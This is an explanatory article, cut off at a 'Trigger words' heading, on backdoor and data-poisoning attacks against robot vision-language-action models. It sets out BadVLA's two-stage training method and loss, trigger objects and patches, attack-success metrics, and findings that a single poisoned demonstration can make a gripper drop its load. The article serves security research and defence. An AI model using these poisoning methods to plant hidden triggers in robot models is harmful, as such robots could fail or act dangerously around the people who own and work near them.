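# Backdoors and other security risks of end-to-end vision-language-action models

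## What is a vision-language-action model, and what is a backdoor in one?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and a plain-language instruction to robot movements. Many VLAs also take in the robot's joint angles. A backdoor in a VLA is learned misbehaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be an object on the table, a patch in the camera image, a word in the instruction, or a pose of the robot's arm. Without the trigger, the robot works normally, so an owner who tests it on everyday tasks will probably not notice the backdoor.

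Robots have traditionally run on a modular pipeline, in which separate parts handle perception, planning and control and pass readable outputs to each other. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes one possible front end, in which a detector draws a box around the object named in the instruction and another model refines the box into an outline. An engineer can display that outline and check whether it surrounds the right object. A vision-language-action model (VLA) goes from pixels to movement inside one network and usually produces no such outline. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a large language model it had trained to generate robot actions directly.

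### From an instruction to seven numbers

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to "put the cup in the box", and the arm runs OpenVLA, a freely downloadable model from 2024 with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). OpenVLA works from the instruction and a single camera picture, with no earlier images, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains.

The vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and converts each patch into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. OpenVLA runs two encoders in parallel, SigLIP for meaning (this is a cup) and DINOv2 for spatial detail (the handle points left). Each produces 256 patch embeddings, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), and the model joins them patch by patch. A small network called the projector then converts the joined embeddings into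 the format a language model uses for words. The language model receives them in the same sequence as the words of the instruction.

The language backbone processes that sequence as a whole. In OpenVLA the backbone is Llama 2, originally a text model, and further training has taught it to relate "cup" to the patches that show one and to output an action. The arm in *BadVLA* (2025), the first dedicated backdoor attack on VLAs, is typical, and each of its actions has the form

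$$a = (\Delta x,\ \Delta y,\ \Delta z,\ \Delta\alpha,\ \Delta\beta,\ \Delta\gamma,\ g).$$

The first three values give the distance the gripper should move along each axis in this step, the next three give its rotation about those axes, and $g$ opens or closes it. Early in the cup task, an action might move the open gripper slightly forward without rotating it. A few seconds later, $g$ changes and the gripper closes.

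The action decoder turns the backbone's output into those seven numbers. A language model can only output tokens, the word fragments in its vocabulary, so OpenVLA represents each number with one token. *OpenVLA* (2024) takes the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of each number's values in the training data and divides it into 256 equal bins. If sideways movements ranged from 2 cm left to 2 cm right per step (an invented figure), each bin would cover about 0.16 mm. The bins replace the 256 least-used entries in Llama 2's vocabulary, and ordinary software converts the seven chosen tokens back into numbers. The arm then moves a little, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats, about six times a second on one high-end consumer graphics card.

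Most newer models decode actions differently. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the first of Physical Intelligence's pi series, attaches a separate "action expert" of 300 million parameters to a vision-language model of 3 billion. Using flow matching, the expert starts from random numbers and shifts them in ten small steps toward a plausible set of movements, expressed as continuous values rather than bins. SmolVLA, a small open model from Hugging Face, a company that hosts public AI models and datasets, uses the same technique and has about half a billion parameters in total, by the count in *E-VLA* (2026).

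Some VLAs do produce readable intermediate output. π0.6, from late 2025, predicts a short sub-task in text as well as the movement. But its action expert also draws on activations throughout the rest of the network (*π*0.6*, 2025), so the text shows only part of what shapes the movement.

### Action chunks

π0 outputs 50 future actions at a time. Such a sequence is an action chunk, and at the model's top rate of 50 actions a second it covers one second of movement. Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025), in *SmolVLA*, describe the usual practice: the robot carries out the entire chunk before a new observation goes to the model. If someone slides the box aside just after a chunk begins, the arm keeps heading for the place where the box was.

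Some systems avoid this by predicting a new chunk at every step and blending the overlaps, but the network must then run continuously, which small onboard computers may not be able to handle. As a compromise, SmolVLA computes the next chunk while the robot is still finishing the current one. This removes the pauses between chunks but lengthens the delay between the camera recording an image and the arm acting on it.

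Chunks have become common because they make fast, smooth movement possible. The original OpenVLA lacks them, and Black and colleagues blame this for its poor results on their tasks, which included folding shirts and clearing tables. *CogACT2* (November 2026) uses chunks of 30. Chunks matter for security because one bad prediction commits the robot to a whole series of movements, which it cannot correct using new camera images until the chunk runs out.

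### How a VLA learns

VLAs learn mainly by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, and the system records a demonstration: the images, the instruction and the action at every moment. Training then adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the actions the person took. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, define the quantity that training minimises (the loss) as an average over demonstrations, which for $N$ of them is

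$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,\le t},\ l_i\right).$$

Here $i$ numbers the demonstrations, $T_i$ is the length of demonstration $i$ and $l_i$ is its instruction. The term after the logarithm is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives the demonstrator's action $a_{i,t}$ at time $t$, given the instruction and the observations so far, $o_{i,\le t}$. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training focuses most on the demonstrator's actions that the model rates least likely. π0 and SmolVLA use a different formula for the same purpose. Their training mixes random noise into the demonstrator's chunk and has the network predict the difference between the noise and the chunk, with squared error as the loss.

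Neither formula has a term for whether an action is safe, whether it serves the instruction, or who recorded it. If in a few demonstrations the arm drops the cup whenever a red mug is nearby, they enter the sum the same way as the normal ones. The model with the lowest loss then drops the cup when the mug is there and places it properly otherwise.

This learning happens in stages, usually run by different groups. Developers first train the vision encoder and language backbone on images and text from the web. Outsiders often cannot inspect that data. SigLIP, DINOv2 and Llama 2, for example, were released without their training data.

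The next stage of training uses robot demonstrations. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 of them, all from Open X-Embodiment, a community collection that pools more than 70 datasets. Black and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of their own recordings plus public ones. SmolVLA was the most open to data from strangers. Shukor and colleagues trained it on 22,900 episodes from 481 datasets that individual practitioners had uploaded to Hugging Face, some of them recorded at home. They selected datasets by robot type, number of episodes, overall quality and frame coverage. These are sensible ways to find useful data, but they would not necessarily expose tampering. Many task descriptions were so vague ("Hold", "Up") that the team had another AI model rewrite them.

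This stage produces a base model, which users then fine-tune on demonstrations from their own robot and tasks. For π0, the simplest tasks needed about 5 hours of such data and the most complex needed 100 hours or more. Users with modest hardware often choose low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves most of the original ones frozen. Other users have a company fine-tune the model for them. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), an October announcement, describes a service in which customers upload their data, the company fine-tunes a model on computers it manages, and the customer's robot gets its actions over the internet.

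The field has changed a good deal since OpenVLA. π0.7 followed in April 2026 and, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), can perform tasks absent from its training data. Google DeepMind introduced its newest model on 10 November, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable VLA. Security research has not kept up. Li and colleagues observe that most published attacks and defences are tested mainly on OpenVLA, because anyone can download it. The newer models also combine a vision-language backbone with an action decoder, but a success rate measured on OpenVLA does not necessarily apply to them.

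### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. It doesn't always create a backdoor. An attacker could, for example, fill a dataset with bad examples that make the robot worse at every task. In a backdoor attack, the attacker ties the misbehaviour to a trigger and tries to keep the clean success rate, the share of tasks the model completes when no trigger is present, close to normal. An attacker who controls the training process can also create a backdoor without poisoning the data, by changing the loss function.

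A backdoor is targeted if it makes the robot do something the attacker chose, such as handing over a knife blade-first, and untargeted if it only makes the robot fail. BadVLA is untargeted. When the trigger is in view, the arm starts out normally and then drifts off course until it misses its grasp.

Backdoors and adversarial inputs can both make a robot fail when something odd comes into view, but they differ in when the attacker acts. An attacker creates an adversarial input after training, by searching for a pattern that makes a clean model (one without a backdoor) fail. A backdoor is planted during training, and its trigger can be something harmless to a clean model. *BadVLA* tested a red mug as the trigger. On a set of long tasks, the clean model succeeded in 96.7% of attempts without the mug and 93.3% with it. The backdoored model also succeeded in 96.7% of attempts without the mug,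 but in none with it.

This changes what a defender has to look for. Adversarial patterns can look strange, and a defender can search for them by attacking a copy of the model, but the mug that triggers a backdoor is an ordinary object. The fault is in the model's parameters and stays there whether or not anyone ever puts the mug on the table.

### Who the attacker may be

The weakest attacker can only contribute demonstrations. This data-only attacker cannot see the model or influence how others train it, so the attack works only if the poisoned episodes survive filtering and still have an effect when mixed with clean ones. Community datasets like those used to train SmolVLA make this kind of attack easy to attempt.

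A dishonest training service has far more power. *BadVLA* assumes such an attacker has full access to the model's architecture and parameters and can insert training samples, alter the loss and interfere with the optimisation. The attacker cannot change the architecture or touch the robot after delivery. Customers who outsource training see little of the process, and if they then use the model over a network, they see only its inputs and actions (black-box deployment). There is no evidence that any commercial provider has planted a backdoor this way, but such arrangements do exist, as with Physical Intelligence's service.

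The security literature calls this setting "Training-as-a-Service", but the term covers two different attacks. In *BadVLA* the service is the attacker and the customer is the victim. Li and colleagues also use it for the reverse case, where a customer submits a poisoned dataset to an honest fine-tuning service and gets back a backdoored model. An honest service could defend itself by screening the data it receives, but this doesn't protect a customer when the service is the attacker.

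The publisher of a base model has much the same technical freedom as a training service. It also has a wider reach, because one release can end up in many robots. But the publisher loses control once users start to fine-tune, so the backdoor has to survive training on data the publisher has never seen.

### Measuring success and attack

Most of the numbers in this literature come from LIBERO, a simulated set of household and tabletop tasks. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for studying how robots keep learning new skills over time, and security researchers adopted it later. It has 130 tasks, each with an instruction and 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by remote control. Three suites of 10 tasks each vary one thing: where the objects are (Spatial), which object to pick up (Object), or what to do with the objects (Goal). The other 100 tasks mix these variations,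 and 10 of them are long, multi-step jobs that researchers usually report separately as LIBERO-Long or Libero_10.

The simulator scores each rollout (one complete attempt at a task) by checking conditions such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the drawer is open". A rollout succeeds if all the task's conditions hold. The success rate is the fraction of rollouts that succeed, regardless of how the robot completes the task.

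Attack success rate (ASR) is harder to pin down, because papers calculate it in different ways. The formula in *BadVLA*, put into simpler symbols, is

$$\text{ASR} = 100\% \times \min\left\{1,\ \left(1 - \frac{A_{\text{trig}}}{B_{\text{trig}}}\right) \times \frac{A_{\text{clean}}}{B_{\text{clean}}}\right\}.$$

$A$ is the attacked model's success rate, and $B$ is that of a baseline model with no backdoor. The subscript "trig" means the trigger is present, and "clean" means it is absent. The left factor measures how much of the baseline's performance the trigger destroys, and the right factor measures how much normal performance the attack preserves.

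On the long tasks, with a small block of pixels as the trigger, the clean baseline succeeded in 96.7% of attempts with or without the block. The attacked model succeeded in 95.0% of attempts without the block and in none with it. The left-hand factor is $1 - 0/96.7 = 1$ and the right-hand one is $95.0/96.7 \approx 0.982$, so the ASR is 98.2%. The trigger worked every time, and the ASR is below 100% only because the attacked model did slightly worse than the baseline without the trigger. That difference may be noise. The published rates mostly move in steps of about 1.7 points, as they would with 60 rollouts per setting, and the gap between 96.7% and 95.0% would then be a single failed attempt.

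Multiplying the two factors gives a compact score but hides a lot of information. *BadVLA* also tried two simpler attacks, one that added triggered examples with random actions to the training data and one that altered the loss. Both left the model unable to do any task. The table compares them with the successful attack and a model with no backdoor, all on the same long tasks.

| Model | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | ASR by the formula |
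|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 96.7% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Working backdoor | 95.0% | 0% | 98.2% |
| Ruined by a simpler attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An ASR of zero can thus belong to a model that works normally or to a useless one, and only the success rates distinguish them. The models in the bottom row broke, which a user would have noticed on the first day, so their scores are not evidence that VLAs resist simple poisoning. Intermediate scores are ambiguous too. In a test on another model, SpatialVLA, the trigger made every attempt to pick up a drink can fail, yet the ASR was only 87.5%, because the attack had also lowered success without the trigger from 80% to 70%.

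The score also doesn't measure harm. An arm that stops above the cup and an arm that swings the cup at a bystander each count as one failed task. A robot that knocks a glass to the floor but still gets the cup into the box may meet every condition the simulator tests, and so count as a success for the model and a failure for the attacker.

This ASR also does not measure how often the robot does what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants the robot to put the cup in the bin needs to know how often the cup ends up there, but the ASR only counts how often the cup is missing from the box. *BadVLA* explicitly leaves severity and targeted attacks to future work. Its 98.2% is evidence that a hidden trigger can reliably disable a robot, but it does not show whether a trigger can make a robot carry out an action the attacker chose.

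## Why does end-to-end coupling let a hidden trigger reach the robot's actions?

End-to-end coupling means that one network handles perception, language and control. Security researchers often cite it as the reason VLAs are exposed to backdoors. They argue that the network usually produces nothing between the camera input and the motor commands that a person or a program can check. So if a trigger shifts the network's internal features (the numbers that represent what the camera sees), nothing stops the shift from changing how the robot moves.

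### What an engineer can check

In a modular pipeline, an engineer can check the rectangle the detector draws around a cup. If a fault makes the detector mark a bottle instead, the error is visible in the rectangle's coordinates. A program could compare those coordinates with a second detector's output before the arm moves.

The modular design also has drawbacks. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving systems, explains that errors propagate from one part to the next and that developers cannot optimise the parts together, as they can in an end-to-end system.

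Errors in a modular system do not always propagate, though. *SoK* (2025), an analysis of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, accounts for later modules that correct earlier mistakes and for failures that require several things to go wrong together. For example, a car that combines a camera with lidar (a laser scanner) may overlook an obstacle only if both sensors miss it.

OpenVLA has no equivalent of the rectangle. Its projector passes only embeddings to the language backbone. A program can record these numbers but has nothing to check them against, because no specification defines what they should be when a cup is on the table. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the internal mechanisms of VLAs as still largely a black box. The paper calls many VLAs "modular" because they attach a separate action expert to a vision-language backbone, but the two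 parts exchange only internal activations, so the join between them is no easier to inspect than any other layer.

Some VLAs write a plan in words that a checker can read before they act. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses such plans to choose between movements. The VLA proposes several action sequences, the system predicts the image each would lead to, and a separate vision-language model judges whether that outcome fulfils the plan. This could catch a backdoor that corrupts the actions but leaves the plan intact. However, the plan comes from the same network that receives the trigger. If the trigger changes the plan to "put the cup in the bin", a robot that puts the cup in the bin passes the check.

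### Whether internal changes reach the motors

A shift in the features can cause harm only if later layers respond to it. Two research groups have tested whether they do by altering the activations of working models and watching what the robot did.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons in OpenVLA associated with words such as "fast" and "slow", then fixed their activity while the model performed LIBERO's long tasks. Raising the activity of the "fast" neurons made the gripper move about 28% farther on average than raising that of the "slow" ones. On a real arm running a version of π0, raising the activity of the "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy along a lower path, but raising that of the "high" neurons changed little.

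The same study found that every layer of both models contributes to the choice of action, and the final layer contributes most. It found no sharp transition from layers that interpret the task to layers that control the arm, so an engineer who wanted to add a check inside the network would have no obvious place to put it.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested a more drastic intervention. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then wrote them into the action expert while the model received a different scene and a different instruction. π0.5, a successor to π0, followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes.

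The effect also appeared on a physical arm. When the researchers injected the recorded activations, the arm switched to the recorded task in all 26 attempts in one orientation and in 18 of 26 in another. It never switched without them or when the researchers injected a random change instead. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 attempts, the arm still went to the old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up whatever block was there. The object's new position was visible to the camera, but the arm did not correct its movement.

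Other models were harder to steer. The figure fell to 57.0% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, whose layers mix information from the backbone and the action expert differently. It measures how often the movement resembles the recorded task more than the instructed one, so a score near 50% is close to an even split. Even so, changing the activations made success at the instructed task collapse in all five VLAs. That suggests an untargeted backdoor, which only has to make the task fail, may carry over between designs more easily than a targeted one that has to produce a particular movement.

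In these experiments, the researchers overwrote the activations directly. A backdoor attacker cannot do this once the robot is in use, and must instead train the model so that the trigger causes the shift.

### How BadVLA makes the trigger shift the features

*BadVLA* (NeurIPS 2025) implants a backdoor in two stages. It treats the model as a perception module, a backbone and an action module, and trains them separately. The first stage changes only the perception module, which in OpenVLA means the projector.

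The attacker keeps an untouched copy of the model as a reference and prepares pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the trigger is present. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert f_\theta(x_i) - f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert f_\theta(x_i') - f_\theta(x_i)\right\rVert^2 .$$

Here $x_i$ is a clean input, $x_i'$ is the same input with the trigger added, and $f$ gives the features rather than the final action. The first term measures how far the clean features have moved from those of the reference copy. Training makes this distance small, so the model still represents ordinary scenes much as before. The second term measures the distance between triggered and clean features, and training makes this distance large because of the minus sign. $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

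Suppose, in an invented example with two features, that a clean picture of the cup gives the features (1, 0) and the same picture with a red mug in it gives (0.98, 0.20). The squared distance between them is about 0.04, so with $\alpha = 1$ the loss is about −0.04. After training, the clean picture still gives (1, 0), but the picture with the mug gives (0.21, 0.98), so the squared distance is about 1.58 and the loss is about −1.58.

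The real model changed in a similar way. *BadVLA* reports that the cosine similarity between clean and triggered features fell from 0.98 before the first stage of the attack to 0.21 after it, which means the angle between them grew from about 11 degrees to about 78.

The attacker specifies only that the network should represent the scene very differently when the mug appears. The loss has no term for the robot's actions, so the backdoor is untargeted.

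In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains the backbone and action module with the ordinary imitation loss on clean demonstrations, which contain neither the trigger nor wrong actions. Inspecting this dataset alone would therefore reveal nothing wrong.

### Why the later modules fail

During the second stage, the backbone and action module learn which action goes with which clean features. The loss does not constrain how they respond to features far from the clean ones. Similarly, a curve fitted to measurements taken between 0 and 10 °C gives a value at 80 °C, but no measurement supports that value.

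When the mug comes into view, the perception module produces unfamiliar features. In a modular pipeline, a detector can return "no cup found" and the planner can stop. OpenVLA's action decoder instead always outputs seven numbers, which the arm carries out.

The arm drifts off course gradually because its errors build up. Each slightly wrong movement changes what the camera sees, and the trigger is still in view when the model chooses the next movement.

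### What the experiments found

The main tests in *BadVLA* used four variants of OpenVLA, each trained for one LIBERO suite, and three triggers: a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. By the paper's own formula, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 98.3% for the block, 97.8% for the mug and 96.1% for the stick across the four suites.

With the trigger present, the backdoored models completed no tasks in ten of the twelve combinations of suite and trigger, and 5% of tasks in the other two. Without the trigger, their success rates were between 93.3% and 100%. Clean models succeeded in at least 93.3% of attempts with the same triggers in view, so the objects themselves did not make the tasks difficult.

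A trigger patch covering only 1% of the image still worked, though less reliably than a larger one, and its position made little difference. Compressing the images or adding noise did little to stop the attack.

SpatialVLA, a model designed for spatial understanding, gave similar results in a different simulator, SimplerEnv. The ASR was 87.5% for picking up a drink can and 100% on two other tasks. This evidence is weaker than the LIBERO results because the clean model succeeded in only 70% to 80% of attempts without the trigger, and every published rate is a multiple of ten, so there may have been as few as ten attempts per setting.

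The most informative experiment removed parts of the attack one at a time. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites, where the clean model's success rate was 96.7%.

| Version of the attack | Success without trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| Without the term that moves triggered features away | 92.1% | 1.2% |
| Without the term that keeps clean features in place | 74.2% | 76.5% |
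| Without the second stage | 0% | 0% |

Removing only the term that moves triggered features away almost eliminated the backdoor, which is good evidence that the shift in features causes the robot to fail. Removing the term that keeps clean features in place hurt normal performance enough that an owner would probably notice. The drop was largest on the long tasks, where success without the trigger fell to 38.3%.

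The bottom row shows that the model failed at every task until the second stage retrained the backbone. If the first stage had left the clean features unchanged, the original backbone should still have been able to use them. The first term must therefore keep those features only roughly in place, and the backbone has to adapt to the small changes that remain.

*BadVLA* argues that end-to-end models are at greater risk of hidden backdoors than modular systems because they are harder to interpret. Its experiments show that a feature shift can pass through a coupled network and disable the robot, but they include no modular system, so they cannot show how often a modular pipeline would have stopped the same shift. It is also unclear how long the backdoor lasts. *BadVLA* reports that it survives further fine-tuning, whereas *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) measured an average attack success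 rate of only 38.8% in simulation after users fine-tuned the model on clean data.

### Modular robots can have backdoors too

A backdoor does not require end-to-end coupling. The first version of *Robot Collapse* (2024), known as TrojanRobot, came out before BadVLA and attacked modular robots, in which a language model plans the steps of a task and a separate vision model finds the objects. The attack adds a malicious module to the pipeline that interferes with perception when a trigger is present. The researchers demonstrated it on a real robot arm with 18 instructions.

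The paper does, however, explain why modular systems are hard to attack by ordinary data poisoning. Developers often use similar language models for planning but very different models for perception, so a backdoor built for one family of vision models transfers poorly to another. The components may also come from different suppliers. An attacker who poisons one component controls only that component, but the final action depends on information from the whole pipeline, so the effect may weaken before it reaches the arm. For instance, if a poisoned detector reports the cup at a point beyond the arm's reach, the planner may find no valid path.

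This supports the coupling argument, and it comes from researchers who were trying to break modular systems. It may also explain why they added their own module instead of relying on poisoned training data.

A readable interface between modules helps only if engineers check it for the right errors. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) searched for perception errors that would make modular driving systems fail, and found some that looked harmless by the usual measures of perception quality. Those measures average over many kinds of error, but a planner may be especially sensitive to one of them. An engineer who monitored only the standard accuracy score would have missed the problem, even with a readable perception output.

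### Joint training can also obstruct the attacker

Coupling may make some backdoors harder to plant. *BadVLA* lists "cross-modal entanglement" among the obstacles its attack had to overcome. Vision, language and action are so closely connected in a VLA that an attacker cannot easily control the robot's movement by changing one input. Long tasks are another obstacle, because a small disturbance can fade over hundreds of steps.

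Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, published in the Findings of the ACL language-technology conference, propose a more specific explanation, which they call gradient interference. A gradient tells the training procedure how to adjust each parameter in order to reduce the loss. A poisoned dataset produces one gradient from the clean examples and another from the backdoor examples, and training follows their sum. Chen and colleagues compare the two directions using

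$$\text{Sim}(\theta) = \frac{g_{\text{clean}} \cdot g_{\text{backdoor}}}{\lVert g_{\text{clean}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{backdoor}}\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means both kinds of example call for the same change, 0 means neither affects the other, and a negative value means they conflict. When the researchers adapted BadVLA to work through poisoned data alone, the value settled around −0.4.

If both gradients have length 1, their sum makes $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ units of progress toward the backdoor, so the model learns it at 60% of the speed it would without the clean gradient. But clean examples usually far outnumber poisoned ones, which can make the clean gradient longer. If it is five times as long, the progress is $1 - 5 \times 0.4 = -1$, and the step undoes some of what the model has learned about the backdoor.

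The conflict is plausible because *BadVLA* measured a similarity of 0.98 between clean and triggered features before the attack. It is hard to train a network to produce different actions for two scenes it represents almost identically, since each correction for one scene disturbs the other. BadVLA avoids this by separating the features in a first stage and teaching the task in a second. But this requires control over the training process, which an attacker who can only alter the data does not have.

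ATAAT tries to remove the conflict for weaker attackers too. If the attacker can only poison the training data, it alters the poisoned images so that their gradient no longer opposes the gradient from clean data. If the attacker can edit the model, it confines the backdoor to parameters that normal tasks rarely use. The similarity between the gradients then stays near zero.

The table shows results for data-only attacks on OpenVLA, all on the LIBERO-Spatial suite. BadNet is a classic attack on image classifiers that pairs a visible patch with a wrong answer. The targeted ASR is the attack's success rate on inputs that contain the trigger, so it is not comparable with the combined score in *BadVLA*. In the last two rows, the image alterations were poorly matched to the attacked model.

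| Attack | Success without trigger | Targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| BadVLA, adapted to use only data | 17.5% | 13.1% |
| ATAAT | 88.8% | 83.5% |
| ATAAT, first poorly matched version | 87.1% | 22.7% |
| ATAAT, second poorly matched version | 89.0% | 14.2% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse of the first two models to gradient interference, but the last two rows make this doubtful. The backdoor mostly failed to form in the models in those rows, yet without the trigger they performed nearly as well as a clean model (91.5%). The same happened on the long tasks when the researchers left out the alteration altogether. Targeted ASR was only 3.2%, but success without the trigger was 88.1%. That version did not collapse, even though it had a visible trigger and wrong actions, much like BadNet.

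Gradient interference may well explain why a backdoor fails to form, but not why some poisoned models lose the ability to do any task while others keep it. Chen and colleagues cite the collapsed models' high training loss as evidence that optimisation failed, rather than that they implemented the attack incorrectly. But a badly adapted attack could also produce a high loss. The same doubt applies to the simple poisoning attacks in *BadVLA*, which also ruined their models.

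Later work suggests that the obstacle is not general. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (November 2026) tested four VLAs, including OpenVLA and π0, and reported effective backdoors with 1% poisoned data. Developers therefore cannot rely on joint training to keep backdoors out.

### What coupling adds

End-to-end coupling removes places where someone could catch a backdoor and widens the range of movements that one backdoor can affect. Backdoors are possible without coupling, and coupling may even hinder a clumsy attacker. How much difference it makes overall is unknown. To measure this, researchers would have to train a coupled and a modular robot for the same tasks, give both the same trigger, and count how often each fails.

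In a modular robot, a backdoor in the detector can cause only the errors a false detection can cause, such as sending the arm to the wrong object, because the planner still computes the path and the controller still sets the speed. In a VLA, the same features influence the direction of movement, the length of each step, the rotation of the wrist and the grip, so a trigger that shifts those features can change any of them, or several at once.

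Coupling also allows triggers that combine several inputs, because the network processes images, language and often the robot's own state together. Chen and colleagues trained a backdoor that depended on both a red cup and the instruction. When the instruction was to pick up a black bowl, the robot succeeded in 95.3% of attempts without the cup and 92.1% with it. When the instruction was to pick up the red cup, the backdoor took effect 94.5% of the time. A tester who left the cup on the table but asked only for the bowl would have seen almost normal behavior. A detector that never receives the instruction could not learn this combined trigger on its own.

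Engineers can still check a VLA's inputs and outputs. For example, Chen and colleagues ran their physical experiments with torque limits and an emergency stop. These safeguards work the same way on modular and end-to-end robots, and they can prevent a violent collision. They do not help when the robot moves gently toward the wrong goal, because a torque limit does not depend on where the cup was supposed to go.

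## How few poisoned demonstrations are enough?

In the simulated test most favourable to the attacker so far, roughly one poisoned demonstration among 432 gave a VLA a reliable backdoor. But when *BadVLA* tested ordinary data poisoning as a baseline, the model could not complete any task in the four LIBERO suites, with or without the trigger.

This conflict matters because an attacker who can only supply data has no other way to plant a backdoor. If the *BadVLA* result held generally, a stranger who uploads bad demonstrations could ruin a model but could not hide a backdoor in it.

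### Random and consistent actions

The obvious difference between the failed attempt and the later ones is the actions paired with the trigger. The baseline in *BadVLA* used random actions, while later attackers used consistent ones. For example, if the trigger appears in 60 training images of an arm carrying a cup, the model can learn a rule when the paired action is always to open the gripper, but not when it is to move the arm left in one image, twist the wrist in the next and raise the arm in another.

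OpenVLA picks each of its seven numbers from 256 bins. When the correct bin is random, the best possible prediction gives every bin a probability of 1/256, so the loss cannot fall below $\log 256 \approx 5.5$ per number, or about 39 per action, however long training lasts. If the correct bin is always the same, the loss can fall almost to zero.

*State Backdoor* (2026) directly compared the two kinds of label in an attack on SmolVLA whose trigger is the arm's starting pose. The poisoned demonstrations contained either random movements or movements opposite to the normal ones. Over five tasks, the random movements harmed the model's normal performance and made the trigger less effective.

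Random labels do not easily explain a total collapse, though. Suppose 10% of the examples are poisoned and the model cannot tell triggered images from clean ones. In any given scene, the correct bin is then the label about 90% of the time, so the model minimizes its loss by giving that bin a probability of about 0.9 and every other bin about 0.0004. A model that picks the most likely bin would still act correctly, with or without the trigger. Even with half the data poisoned, the correct bin would be far more likely than any other.

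Real training does not follow this calculation exactly, and noisy examples can destabilise it. But the collapse could also come from a mistake in the implementation, and *BadVLA* does not state what share of the data was poisoned. Its brief description of the labels could also mean that all the triggered images shared one randomly chosen action, in which case the labels were consistent and cannot explain the collapse.

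Chen and colleagues' rival explanation, gradient interference, has a similar weakness. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* measured this interference in OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA that outputs action chunks, with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. Under ordinary shared training, the gradients from clean and poisoned examples opposed each other 68% of the time, with an average similarity of about −0.10. Yet a model trained this way, with a specially optimised trigger object, completed 89.2% of its normal tasks and carried out the attacker's task in 68.8% of triggered attempts. Interference therefore need not ruin a model, although the conflict here was milder than the −0.4 that Chen and colleagues measured.

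The labels probably contributed to the failure in *BadVLA*, but nobody has rerun its baseline with only the labels changed. The later studies do show that the failure was not a general property of VLAs.

### One poisoned episode

*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as TabVLA, reports the smallest effective amount of poisoned data. The attack targets a single command, making the gripper open and drop what the arm is carrying when a red dot appears in the corner of the camera image. The attacker can alter a small part of the fine-tuning data but cannot see the model or the training code. The paper tests the attack on OpenVLA, fine-tuned on 432 demonstrations from LIBERO-Spatial.

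Xu and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) as the share of valid triggered rollouts in which the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds of the trigger appearing. They also tried a trigger word in the instruction instead of the dot. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Share of episodes poisoned | Approximate number | ASR with the dot | ASR with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 | 99.67% | 100% |
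| 1.25% | 5 | 99.83% | 66.67% |
| 0.31% | 1 | 98.67% | 31.17% |

Without the trigger, the models with the dot backdoor kept at least 98.5% of the clean model's success rate.

A single poisoned episode gives the model around 60 examples of the dot paired with an open gripper, because episodes in the dataset average about 123 frames and the attack relabels roughly half the frames of each episode it poisons. The behavior is also simple to learn, since the attack changes only one of the seven numbers in each action and the model already opens the gripper whenever it puts something down.

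The consistency of the poisoned labels also matters. Training on action chunks splits each demonstration into overlapping windows, so the same moment appears in several training examples. If an attacker relabelled only isolated moments, the windows could give conflicting gripper actions. Xu and colleagues avoid this by relabelling a continuous stretch.

A backdoor trained with a dot in one place may not work when the dot appears elsewhere. For a model trained with the dot alone, moving the dot from the corner to the centre of the image lowered the ASR from 99.5% to 0.5%, while moving the dot to the opposite corner left it at 85.5%. The backdoor still worked on tasks from another suite, LIBERO-Goal, where the gripper opened in 96.3% of the 134 rollouts that reached the point where the trigger could appear.

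The sensitivity to position may explain a much weaker result on a physical arm, where the trigger was a blue cube on the table whose position in the camera image shifts as the arm moves. With 4% of the episodes poisoned, the attack worked in only 20% of 200 attempts on a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper comparing attacks and written by an overlapping group of researchers, reports the same 20% for the same arm, model and number of attempts, so both papers are probably describing the same experiment.

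### Trigger words

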